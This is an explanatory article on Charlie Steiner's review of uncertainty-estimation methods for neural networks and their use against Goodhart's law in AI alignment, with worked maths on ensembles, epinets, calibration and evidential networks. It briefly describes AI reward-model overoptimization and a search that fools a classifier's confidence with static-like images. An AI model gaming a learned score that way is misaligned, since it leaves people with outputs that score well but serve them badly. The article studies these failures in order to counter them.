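# Charlie Steiner's review of neural network uncertainty estimation for AI alignment

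## What Steiner reviewed, why, and how readers responded

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, such as photographs with their labels or sentences with their next words. The trained network will give an answer to almost any input, even one unlike any of the examples, and the answer alone gives little indication of how far to trust it. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that tries to add error bars to these answers.

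On 5 December 2023, Charlie Steiner posted a survey of that branch, *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Steiner has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and writes independently about value learning, the part of alignment about how an AI could learn human values. The review opens by imagining that someone has built a model of human values that takes in a situation and returns a goodness rating, and wants to know the error bars on that rating.

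Steiner's review is short for a survey of a research field, at about eleven minutes' reading plus 37 notes, and he gives his opinion on nearly everything in it.

### The methods, in the review's order

Steiner begins with the Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single setting. Many curves can pass close to the same few points on a graph. A Bayesian network weights all of them by plausibility, so it gives a spread of answers for each input. Steiner treats this as the ancestor of nearly every other method. The other methods exist because nobody can run the full calculation on a large network.

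The next method is the ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as an uncertainty estimate.

The review then discusses the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which takes up much of the literature. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that a model assigns to the outcome itself, such as a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and researchers in this field measure it by how much plausible models disagree. Suppose a dozen gamblers have each watched a bent coin for five throws. Their estimates of how often it lands heads will differ, and that disagreement is epistemic uncertainty. After another thousand throws their estimates would converge, but they still could not tell how the next throw would land, and the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

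Other methods need less compute. They add random noise inside one network and measure how much the output changes. The noise is usually dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. Steiner calls this "theoretically silly" but concedes that it works well enough for people to keep using it.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Many papers describe ways to adjust a trained network's outputs so that they are well calibrated. But a network that is well calibrated on familiar cases may not be on out-of-distribution ones, meaning cases unlike the data it learned from. Similarly, a forecaster with an excellent record on ordinary London days may have no idea what the weather will do after a large volcanic eruption.

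The last approach is higher-order models, which are networks trained to output a distribution over probabilities instead of one probability per answer. If an ordinary model puts the chance of rain at 30%, a higher-order model might put it between 10% and 50%, most likely near 30%.

After surveying the methods, Steiner compares them, tentatively ranks ensembles first, lists research the field ought to do, and closes with doubts about whether any of it measures what alignment needs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives several of the same methods a lukewarm assessment in its introduction *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Ensembles can take a lot of computation and carry no mathematical guarantee, and Bayesian inference is hard to apply to most large networks. Conformal prediction, which Steiner covers in one sentence, outputs a set of answers meant to contain the right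 one at a chosen rate. It does have guarantees, but they rest on assumptions that are unlikely to hold in the real world.

Nearly all of these methods put error bars on a network's outputs. Steiner also wanted them for latent features, the quantities inside a network that represent concepts such as "dog". If designers use a concept from an AI's own picture of the world to tell it what to produce more of, the AI may produce things to which the concept no longer properly applies.

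### The worry behind the survey

That concern comes from Steiner's earlier five-post sequence, *Reducing Goodhart*. It is named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking what we want once we optimize it hard. Steiner gives the example of a 100-question test whose scores correlate with how much students know. If schools reorganize around the test, they will teach the 100 answers and little else. In another example, trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they brought out of the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard trash and tear it into smaller pieces.

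Machine learning has a version of the dolphins' trick. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score an AI's outputs, and developers then train the AI to score well. Overoptimization means optimizing a learned score past the point where a higher score means a better result.

Steiner came to think that the usual framing of Goodhart's law led to nonsense. It supposes that people have a true set of values, V, and that the AI has a proxy for them, U. However closely U matches V in everyday life, a powerful optimizer will find the cases where they differ. Steiner's objection was that there is no V. A human being is a physical system, and an observer must choose how to model it before inferring values from it, including which behaviour counts as a mistake and what to do when the person says different things on different days. A reluctant addict wants heroin under one model and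 does not under another, and both models can fit every recorded fact about the addict.

Steiner therefore restates the law as a relation between models: pushing the world to be extremely good according to one interpretation of human values often makes it bad according to others. Steiner counts this as progress because anyone can compare two models without access to the true values, which nobody can inspect.

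One reader of the first post saw no harm in preferences that change with the environment, as long as they are coherent within each environment. Steiner answered that they are not coherent even there. Another reader suggested that if no true values exist, the difficulty of aiming an AI at them may get worse instead of going away. This second objection is hard to answer, because comparing models helps only if the problem shows up in some of them, and models that share a mistake will give the same wrong answer.

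The restatement does offer a way to say where a model of someone's values should no longer guide action. Steiner compares inferred values to the ideal gas law, the textbook relation between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law works well for air in a room but fails for a gas about to turn liquid. Physicists treat it as a regularity with a domain of validity, the range of situations in which a model or concept still works, and not as a fundamental truth. "This person likes sweet things" is a similar regularity. It predicts a good deal about what the person will choose to eat, but an AI should not conclude from it that the person's ideal life is an endless supply of sugar.

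Steiner proposes that an AI detect the edge of such a domain by keeping many models of the person and checking where they stop agreeing. Imagine ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a proposed meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The plain average is 101.8, so an AI that uses the average will order the meal. Steiner would prefer to combine the models in a way that gives more weight to the lower ratings, or that marks a meal down when the ratings are far apart.

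Under the final post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, a reader condensed this into a rough engineering plan. The reader said that a person's values are ill-defined in strange situations, that an ensemble of models of those values will reveal this by giving incompatible verdicts, and that designers can set up the AI to avoid such situations. Steiner objected to the summary's claim that we trust our own future preferences in weird situations. Steiner would not trust them, at least where something has picked the situation precisely because it makes human judgement go wrong. The reader granted this but noted that sometimes every option is out-of-distribution, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. An AI that avoids every situation on which its value models disagree might therefore never do anything new.

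Building the reader's version would require a way to measure disagreement among neural networks, and the literature on epistemic uncertainty has several. These measures fit Steiner's argument only loosely, however. Steiner wrote in the sequence that if there were one correct model of a person and we did not know which it was, the right policy would be ordinary Bayesian averaging, outlandish meals included, and there would be no basis for extra caution at the edge of a domain. Steiner's case for caution depends on there being no single correct model. Steiner also called the many-models picture largely a theoretical convenience that engineers need not copy.

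### Three uses for error bars

Steiner's review gives three practical reasons why an AI might need uncertainty estimates. One is active learning, or choosing which examples to send to human labellers. Labels cost money, so it makes sense to ask about the cases on which the model is least sure. Another is out-of-distribution detection, or noticing that an input is unlike the training data, such as a chest X-ray given to a network that has seen only cats and dogs.

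The remaining use, correcting for the optimizer's curse, bears most directly on Goodhart's law. Steiner cites a 2006 paper on the subject by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Suppose 100 options are all worth 0, and each estimate of their worth has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate is the one with the largest upward error, and on average it looks worth about 2.5. With 10,000 options, it looks worth about 3.9, so searching more options leads to a larger error even though the options are no better and the estimates no noisier.

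When every estimate is equally noisy, correcting for the curse shrinks them all in the same proportion and doesn't change their order, so the curse leads to disappointment but not to a worse decision. A reader of the Goodhart sequence pointed this out, and Steiner agreed, adding that a learned model's estimates are normally not equally noisy. For example, curves fitted to the same points stay close together near the data but can diverge far from it.

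Unequal noise changes the choice. Let the true values of the options come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise on an estimate. The best guess at the true value is then

$$\text{corrected value} = \frac{\text{estimate}}{1 + s^2}$$

One option has an estimate of 5 with noise of 3, so its corrected value is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. A second has an estimate of 3 with noise of 0.5, so its corrected value is 3 divided by 1.25, or 2.4. The correction therefore reverses their ranking. If the first option is a scheme unlike anything in the training data and the second is a modest improvement on familiar practice, the correction favours staying close to the training data.

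The advice depends on accurate error bars. If the model's noise estimate for the first option had also been 0.5, the 5 would have shrunk only to 4 and the wild scheme would have won. The noise estimate has to exceed about 1.04 to change the choice. The result also depends on the assumed spread of true values. If their standard deviation were 4 instead of 1, the corrected values would be 3.2 and about 2.95, and the noisy option would be the better choice even with accurate error bars. An AI that corrects for the curse therefore needs sound estimates of both its own errors and how good options tend to be in general.

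### Reception

The review drew a modest response. In April 2026 it had 74 points, LessWrong's weighted tally of votes, and three comments. That score is high for Steiner, since only one of the twenty most recent posts then listed on Steiner's author page had more points, a piece on dual-use alignment research with 127. But the review drew much less discussion than a post on Rabin's paradox, a puzzle about attitudes to risk, which had 19 points and 42 comments.

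The review received three comments. In one, a reader thanks Steiner and seconds the list of research wishes. In another, a reader praises the post and asks whether the field's methods could improve forecasting by language models, linking to Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. The third is Steiner's reply. Nobody disputed a claim or a ranking, but three comments are too few to show whether specialists accepted the review's conclusions, rejected them or never saw them.

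The most serious criticism on the page comes from Steiner, who added a note at the top on 27 January 2024 saying that the post neglects an entire sub-field, the estimation of uncertainty in learned representations, and that a follow-up might cover it. The author page lists three posts after that date, none of them the follow-up: the one on Rabin's paradox, a short review of *AI For Humanity*, and a simulation of proportional voting methods from January 2026.

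## The case for measuring disagreement among many networks

Steiner's review tentatively ranks ensembles first. The best theoretical argument for them is that they approximate a Bayesian neural network with less computation.

### From Bayes's rule to ordinary training

Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters of a network and $D$ for the training data. The prior, $P(\theta)$, is the plausibility of each setting of the parameters before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood, $P(D\mid\theta)$, is the probability that a network with that setting assigns to the data. Bayes's rule combines them into the posterior, the plausibility of each setting once the data are in:

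$$P(\theta\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(D)}$$

The denominator is the same for every setting. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, with variance $\sigma^2$ for each parameter, then taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

$$-\log P(\theta\mid D)=-\log P(D\mid\theta)+\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the log loss, summed over the examples, which penalizes a network for giving a low probability to what actually happened. The second is L2 regularization, a common penalty on large parameters. Together they make up the training loss, $L(\theta)$, and so

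$$P(\theta\mid D)\propto e^{-L(\theta)}$$

The lowest point of the loss is therefore the peak of the posterior. Training a network in this way does part of a Bayesian calculation, but keeps only the most plausible setting. A setting whose loss is 0.1 higher is still 90% as plausible, and it may give a quite different answer on an unfamiliar input.

A full Bayesian prediction would also include all the other settings of the network's weights. Nobody can enumerate them, so researchers use Monte Carlo methods, which move through the settings step by step and visit each region in proportion to its plausibility. Each step requires recalculating the slope of the loss. For a toy problem with six data points and a network of 100 hidden units, Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, drew 1,000 samples with 150 steps each. One shortcut is to fit a bell curve to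 the bottom of the loss basin, but Steiner warns that this gives bad results because real basins can be flat in some directions and bumpy at small scales.

### Plain and anchored ensembles

An ensemble requires only ordinary training, repeated perhaps ten times from different random starting values. Steiner likes that the method assumes little about the networks, which need not have finished training, share an architecture or use a loss that scores predictions. However, training and running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as one.

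It is less clear what the spread of the members' answers means. If L2 regularization pulls every network towards zero, the networks tend to reach the same solution and the spread is too small. Without regularization they differ more, but they overfit the data. Pearce and colleagues instead give each network its own target. Before training network $j$, they draw a random setting $a_j$ from the prior, which they call its anchor. The network then minimizes

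$$\text{Loss}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(y_n-\hat y_{j,n})^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_i^2}\,(\theta_{j,i}-a_{j,i})^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $\hat y_{j,n}$ is the network's prediction of the true value $y_n$, $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the prior variance of parameter $i$. The first sum measures how well the network fits the data, and the second pulls each parameter towards its anchor instead of towards zero.

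Pearce and colleagues prove that if the prior and the likelihood are both normal distributions over the parameters, the anchored networks have the right mean but usually too small a variance. A single parameter is enough to show why. Let the prior have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the data alone would give an estimate $d$, also with variance 1. The posterior mean is then $d/2$, and the posterior variance is

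$$\frac{1}{1/1+1/1}=0.5$$

Each anchored network ends up at $(d+a)/2$, halfway between the data's estimate $d$ and its own anchor $a$. Only $a$ differs between networks, and because $a$ has variance 1, $a/2$ has variance 0.25. The other 0.25 is missing because every network fits the same data, including the noise. Drawing the anchors with variance 2 would fix this, but the right correction depends on how informative the data are about each parameter, which nobody knows in advance for a real network.

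The ensemble's variance matches the posterior variance when the data carry no information about the parameter. The posterior variance then equals the prior's, which is 1, and each network stays at its anchor, so the ensemble's variance is also 1. For example, if a digit recognizer's training images all have blank corners, they carry no information about the weights attached to the corner pixels. Those weights still affect the answer when someone writes in a corner. The anchored ensemble is therefore most accurate about the parameters that matter on unfamiliar inputs, which is where Steiner wants error bars. Its variance for those parameters comes from the prior, so a bad prior will still give bad error bars.

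### The six-point figure and harder tests

Steiner reproduces a figure from the same paper in which several methods fit six points taken from the curve $y=x\sin(5x)$. His caption describes the "ground truth" panel as a Bayesian neural network, but the panel shows a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. A Bayesian neural network becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity, and on a problem this small the Gaussian process can be calculated exactly. The ground truth is therefore the correct Bayesian answer under an assumed prior, and a method can match it closely and still be wrong about the curve.

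The Monte Carlo method and an ensemble of ten anchored networks both gave error bands much like the Gaussian process's. Dropout did worse, and so did variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior and often ignores correlations between parameters. Steiner notes that dropout and variational inference were less confident than the ensemble near the data points and more confident far from them. Changing the activation function also changed the bands considerably, so each set of bands looks overconfident if we are unsure which architecture to use. Steiner suggests building ensembles with varied architectures.

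In harder tests, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on eight of the ten kinds of clothing in an image collection, then counted how often the networks gave a single answer a probability of 90% or more on images from outside those eight kinds. A single network did so on 36% of random noise images, and five anchored networks did so on 0.6%. On the two withheld kinds, sneakers and trousers, the single network did so 58% of the time and the anchored networks 45%, while five networks pulled towards zero did slightly better, at 43%. Anchoring an ensemble therefore helped greatly with noise but much less with unfamiliar clothing, and a concept pushed slightly too far is more like the unfamiliar clothing.

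The paper also gives a reason to distrust some of the field's benchmarks. On a standard set of regression problems, a single network that gave every input the same error bar came surprisingly close to the ensembles, and on one dataset it beat them. Pearce and colleagues concede that this method should do badly on any real test of uncertainty.

### The 51% coin

Measuring disagreement among networks can miss aleatoric uncertainty entirely. Steiner imagines a dozen networks trained to bet on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. Every network correctly bets on heads, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty even though the bet loses 49% of the time. Networks that output probabilities avoid this problem because each gives heads a probability of about 0.51, which shows the chance of losing. But training networks to output probabilities requires a loss that scores predictions, which mostly gives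 up the freedom that Steiner liked in ensembles.

### Dropout, a cheaper source of variation

Developers normally use dropout only during training, so that a network does not depend too heavily on any one unit. To estimate uncertainty, they leave it on after training and run the same input many times. This works with any network trained with dropout, needs no further training, and requires storing only one network. Each run takes a full pass through the network, so 128 runs need more computation per answer than an ensemble of ten networks.

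Some researchers justify dropout sampling as an approximation to Bayesian inference, though later papers found that the approximation can be very poor. The designer chooses what fraction of units to switch off, and if that fraction is fixed, nothing makes the noise shrink as data accumulate, even though uncertainty about the parameters should shrink. This supports Steiner's view that dropout sampling is theoretically silly. Steiner guesses that it works anyway because networks trained on partly noisy data learn to fall back on a catch-all answer when an input looks garbled. Dropout may add enough noise to push the network towards that answer, which reduces overconfidence.

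### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) provide the main historical evidence for Steiner's ranking in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They compared ten-member ensembles with single networks, dropout, variational inference, last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference, and temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence with one number. They trained networks on two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on copies of the photographs distorted in 80 ways (16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each).

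The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between a method's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The median is the error for a typical distortion, and a quarter of the distortions gave errors above the upper quartile.

| Method (Ovadia and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
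| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Steiner wrote that all the methods were "pretty close". That is fair for dropout and ensembles at the median, but at ImageNet's upper quartile the ensemble's error was half of dropout's. Performance under strong distribution shift matters most for Steiner's purpose, so the benchmark supports the ranking more firmly than the review does.

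Ensembles were also the most accurate under shift. Their larger size does not explain this, because doubling the number of filters in a single network did not produce a similar improvement. Most of the gain came from the first five members, though increasing the number to 50 still helped a little.

Ensembles did not do best in every test. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, variational inference had the worst accuracy on clean images but gave the best probabilities once the digits were heavily rotated or shifted sideways. Variational inference was hard to get working on larger problems, though, and Ovadia and colleagues warn that rankings on MNIST do not carry over to other datasets. On advertising data, dropout overtook ensembles on one of the main measures after the researchers scrambled more than 60% of the categorical entries.

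Steiner's review mistakenly describes one part of the benchmark as language modelling. In that part, an LSTM, an older design for handling sequences, sorted newsgroup posts into ten topics. Sentences from a language-modelling corpus were used only as examples of text unlike the training data. Ensembles clearly did best on this test too, but the result is evidence about classifying text, not predicting the next word.

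Ensembles were the best method but still unreliable. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to recognize ten classes of bacteria from DNA and then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles did best in this test too, but when they gave an answer 90% confidence or more, it was right less than 65% of the time.

### Epinets

A cheaper rival to ensembles already existed when Steiner wrote, though the review does not mention it. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, introduced the epinet, a small network attached to a large one. It takes the large network's internal features, $\phi(x)$, together with a random vector $z$, and adds a correction to the large network's output $\mu(x)$:

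$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma^L(\phi(x),z)+\sigma^P(\phi(x),z)$$

The function $\sigma^P$ is random and stays fixed, while training adjusts $\sigma^L$ so that the total fits the data for every likely $z$. Far from the data, the random part can still affect the output, much as an anchor does. Each new $z$ gives another plausible answer, and the large network only has to run once for all of them.

Osband and colleagues judge uncertainty by joint predictions, meaning predictions of several labels at once. Suppose a network gives a drawing a 50% chance of being labelled a rabbit and 50% a duck. People may be split, or the network may have seen too few examples. These cases can be separated by having the network predict the labels that two random people would give. If people are split, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. If everyone agrees but the network has not learned which label they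 use, "both rabbit" and "both duck" have probability 0.5 each. When both labels turn out to be "rabbit", the first forecast has a log loss of 1.39 and the second 0.69, even though they give the same probabilities for any single label.

On ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, using fewer parameters than two of them. Adding the epinet barely changed the network's ordinary predictions. The joint-prediction result seriously challenges the case for training many separate networks. It challenges Steiner's underlying idea less, since an epinet also measures disagreement among plausible answers.

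Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, then tested both methods on altered and unfamiliar images. Ensembles of up to 30 networks did not match epinets, and their calibration on distorted photographs got worse as they grew. Lu and colleagues also compared ensembles with deeper single networks of similar total size, and the single networks generally did better, which may explain the apparent contradiction with Ovadia and colleagues. Sharpening the ensemble's averaged predictions would remove the growing calibration error.

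Two results from Lu and colleagues should worry anyone who relies on ensembles. The first comes from ImageNet-A, a test set of pictures selected to fool a network design called ResNet-50. Adding more ResNet-50 members to an ensemble did not improve its accuracy on these pictures, which is what one would expect if the members share a weakness. The second is that the ensembles were more confident, on average, about objects from outside every training category than about familiar pictures. Epinets did only slightly better, and Lu and colleagues call them "far from the complete solution". Most of this team had also invented the epinet, so tests by other groups would be stronger evidence.

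### Transformers

Steiner asked for benchmarks on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One had appeared a year earlier in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022), which used an epinet to choose the examples for people to label when training the transformer BERT. BERT then reached its baseline performance with half the data. Earlier work had concluded that ensembles didn't help choose examples for language models, but in these experiments ensembles and dropout both helped, and the epinet matched them with less computation. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) applies the same design to languages with little labelled text.

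*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles of transformers, including versions of GPT2, BERT and T5 with up to 770 million parameters, on six text-classification tasks. An ensemble could mix architectures, as Steiner had wanted. The size of the raw disagreement between members depends on training choices such as the learning rate, which developers make for other reasons. *JUCAL* therefore fits two numbers on held-out data. One adjusts how confident each member is, and the other stretches or shrinks the differences between members.

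With this correction, ensembles of five beat temperature-scaled ensembles of 50 on most datasets and measures, and took about a tenth of the compute to run. The researchers also compared models trained on a tenth of the data with models trained on all of it. In the larger ensembles, epistemic uncertainty was lower with the full data on all six tasks, while aleatoric uncertainty showed no consistent trend. This is good evidence that disagreement tracks a lack of data, as expected from theory.

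The correction also poses a problem for Steiner's use, because raw disagreement has no reliable scale and setting one takes labelled examples, which are scarcest in the unfamiliar situations where an AI would most need error bars. The study doesn't settle which method is best on transformers, since it compares ways of calibrating ensembles and leaves out dropout and epinets. Its models classify text, so it also leaves open how these methods rank on a large model that writes text.

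## The case for having one network report its own uncertainty

A classifier already outputs a probability for each answer, which can serve as an uncertainty estimate with no extra computation. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 80%, a user can read the other 20% as the chance of a mistake. Steiner considers this a good estimate when training data are plentiful.

The log loss gives a reason to expect this to work, because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. If it rains on 70% of days like today, a forecast of 70% has an expected loss of 0.611, compared with 0.632 for a forecast of 60% and 0.639 for a forecast of 80%. Training on this loss therefore pushes a network towards the true probabilities, at least on the kind of data it was trained on.

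### Temperature scaling

In practice, image classifiers became more accurate and worse calibrated at the same time, according to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The remedy that worked best there, surprisingly often, was also the simplest. A classifier's last layer produces a score $z_j$ for each answer $j$. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, $T$, before turning them into probabilities:

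$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% when the temperature $T$ is 1. When $T$ is 2, they give 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. As *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) explains, developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled examples. But the same $T$ applies to every input, so if a network is well calibrated on familiar photographs and overconfident on strange ones, no single $T$ will calibrate it on both.

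Steiner likes that this kind of correction works on any trained model and combines easily with other methods. Steiner points out that the base version of GPT-4, before it was trained as an assistant, was very well calibrated, even on unseen test questions. Steiner expects models' probabilities to be reliable over a wider range of inputs as the models get better at generalizing.

Steiner still doubts that calibration will be enough for alignment, because it applies only to outputs with known right answers. Nobody has a list of correct values for a network's internal "dog" feature, so there is nothing to fit $T$ to.

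Calibration is also especially vulnerable to search. Suppose an AI changes a picture pixel by pixel until a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 99.9%. Each change that raises the probability also lowers the stated uncertainty, which is one minus the probability. The final picture may look like static to a person, yet its stated uncertainty is 0.1%. An ensemble's disagreement is a separate quantity, which a search for high probabilities does not automatically reduce. Steiner expects that a search could fool the other methods too, but that calibration is the easiest to fool.

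### Language models before and after post-training

Early results seemed to support Steiner's expectation about better models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers that GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale.

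Later work points to the training loss instead. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration over meanings rather than exact wordings. Size made little difference on this measure, and even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

The paper then compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers were both trained with a proper loss, and both were fairly well calibrated. The third version was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the responses that people preferred. DPO does not use a proper loss, and this version was badly calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared,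 and that further fine-tuning could correct much of the miscalibration.

Developers can also repair calibration without labelled data by using a pre-trained model as a reference. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% using the much smaller Gemma-3-12B as the reference. On a set of medical questions, the same method reduced a DPO-trained Llama model's error from 25.2% to 5.4%. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses the pre-trained model as a reference, and warns that better calibration may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

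So Steiner was right about base models, but people mostly use post-trained ones. Calibration can also fail when a model reasons step by step. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that a model's answers will be calibrated if the model can predict their spread before it starts writing. The model often can't do this when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

A language model can also state its confidence in words, which *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) treats as a separate family of methods. Steiner groups this approach with higher-order models, but "I am 70% sure" is an ordinary probability. Developers can train a model to state such probabilities by checking whether its answers were right and applying a proper loss. A range such as "somewhere between 50% and 90%" is a higher-order statement, which is much harder to train.

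### Evidential deep learning

The usual higher-order model outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities. For a coin it has two parameters, which work roughly like counts of heads and tails. The parameters (1,1) and (50,50) both give heads a probability of 50%. But with (1,1) every bias from 0% to 100% is equally likely, while with (50,50) there is about a 95% chance that the bias is between 40% and 60%. After one more head, the predicted probability of heads rises to 67% for (1,1) but only to 50.5% for (50,50).

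Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained a network to output such parameters directly. For each of $K$ classes, the network produces a non-negative number $e_k$, called the evidence for that class. Then

$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_k\alpha_k,\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ are the Dirichlet parameters, $\hat p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $u$ is the uncertainty. With ten classes and no evidence, $S$ is 10 and $u$ is 1, which means total uncertainty. If the network assigns 40 units of evidence to one class and none to the others, $S$ is 50, $u$ falls to 0.2, and that class gets a probability of 82%.

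The training loss has a term for prediction error, a term for the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, and a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. The penalty pushes the network to report high uncertainty when it can't classify an example correctly.

Sensoy and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. The evidential network was far more uncertain about the letters than an ensemble, dropout or several approximations to Bayesian networks. Its accuracy on digits was 99.3%, the same as the ensemble's. It also did best when the networks were trained on photographs of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks and then tested on photographs of aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer.

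Steiner found the result on letters impressive but questioned whether so much uncertainty was correct. Someone who knew only digits would guess that a "B" was an 8, or perhaps a squashed 13, but surely not a 2. Spreading the probability evenly over all ten digits ignores that knowledge.

The objection applies to the test as well as the network. Sensoy and colleagues counted maximum uncertainty as the ideal response to every letter, so their test could not penalize a network for being too uncertain. The photographs raise the same problem, because a car looks more like a truck than a frog. An AI that was maximally uncertain in every unfamiliar situation would be cautious, but it could not tell a slightly unusual plan from a bizarre one.

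### Why single labels are not enough

Steiner also cites a more basic problem. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude that no loss seems to reward honest higher-order reports the way the log loss rewards honest probabilities. They hedge because their theorems cover only losses that meet certain conditions. But if we require the honest report to be the unique best one, a short argument rules out every loss that uses single labels.

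Imagine two coins. The first is fair, and the network has learned this. The second always lands the same way up, but the network has no information about which way. An honest report for the first coin puts all its weight on a bias of 50%. An honest report for the second puts half its weight on 0% and half on 100%. Let $L(R,y)$ be the loss when the network reports $R$ and the coin lands on $y$, and let $\bar p$ be the average probability of heads under the network's information. The expected loss is

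$$\bar p\,L(R,\text{heads})+(1-\bar p)\,L(R,\text{tails})$$

Both coins have a $\bar p$ of 0.5, so for any $L$, a given report has the same expected loss for both. The best report for the fair coin is therefore also the best for the other coin.

Something other than the data must therefore set the confidence of an evidential network. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, identify it as the strength of the regularization penalty, $\lambda$, which the designer chooses. They show that several popular losses all train the network towards the same target. For a fair coin, with the usual starting parameters of (1,1), the target is

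$$\alpha=\left(1+\frac{0.5}{\lambda},\;1+\frac{0.5}{\lambda}\right)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the target is (51,51) and $u$ is about 0.02. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the target is (6,6) and $u$ is about 0.17. The amount of data does not appear in the formula, so the target is the same after a thousand tosses as after a million. The loss that Sensoy and colleagues preferred also has a fixed target, though not one given by such a simple formula. Shen and colleagues confirmed the problem on real images. As they added training data, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

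In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained 100 ordinary networks, each on a freshly drawn dataset, and used the spread of their predictions as the standard. Evidential networks did not match this spread at any of the penalty strengths tried. They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" that the network divides among the training examples.

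A network that shares out a fixed budget of uncertainty can still give more of it to less familiar inputs. This probably explains the good results on letters, and it may be enough for spotting unfamiliar inputs or choosing which examples to label, since both tasks only require ranking inputs by uncertainty. Correcting for the optimizer's curse also requires error bars of the right size, because their size determines how far to shrink each estimate. Evidential networks are therefore least suited to this correction, which is the use that matters most for Goodhart's law.

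Shen and colleagues improved them by training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The final network was nearly the best at detecting both unfamiliar images and its own mistakes, and its uncertainty shrank as it was trained on more data. But the method requires training an ensemble first, so it saves computation only when the finished network runs. Work on the evidential approach continues, for example in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), which cites several of these critiques.

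### Learning from pairs of answers

As in the rabbit-and-duck example, a second observation separates the two cases. The fair coin lands heads twice with probability 0.25, and the other coin does so with probability 0.5. Osband and colleagues used this difference to judge a network's predictions, and Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) use it to train a network in *Experts Don't Cheat*.

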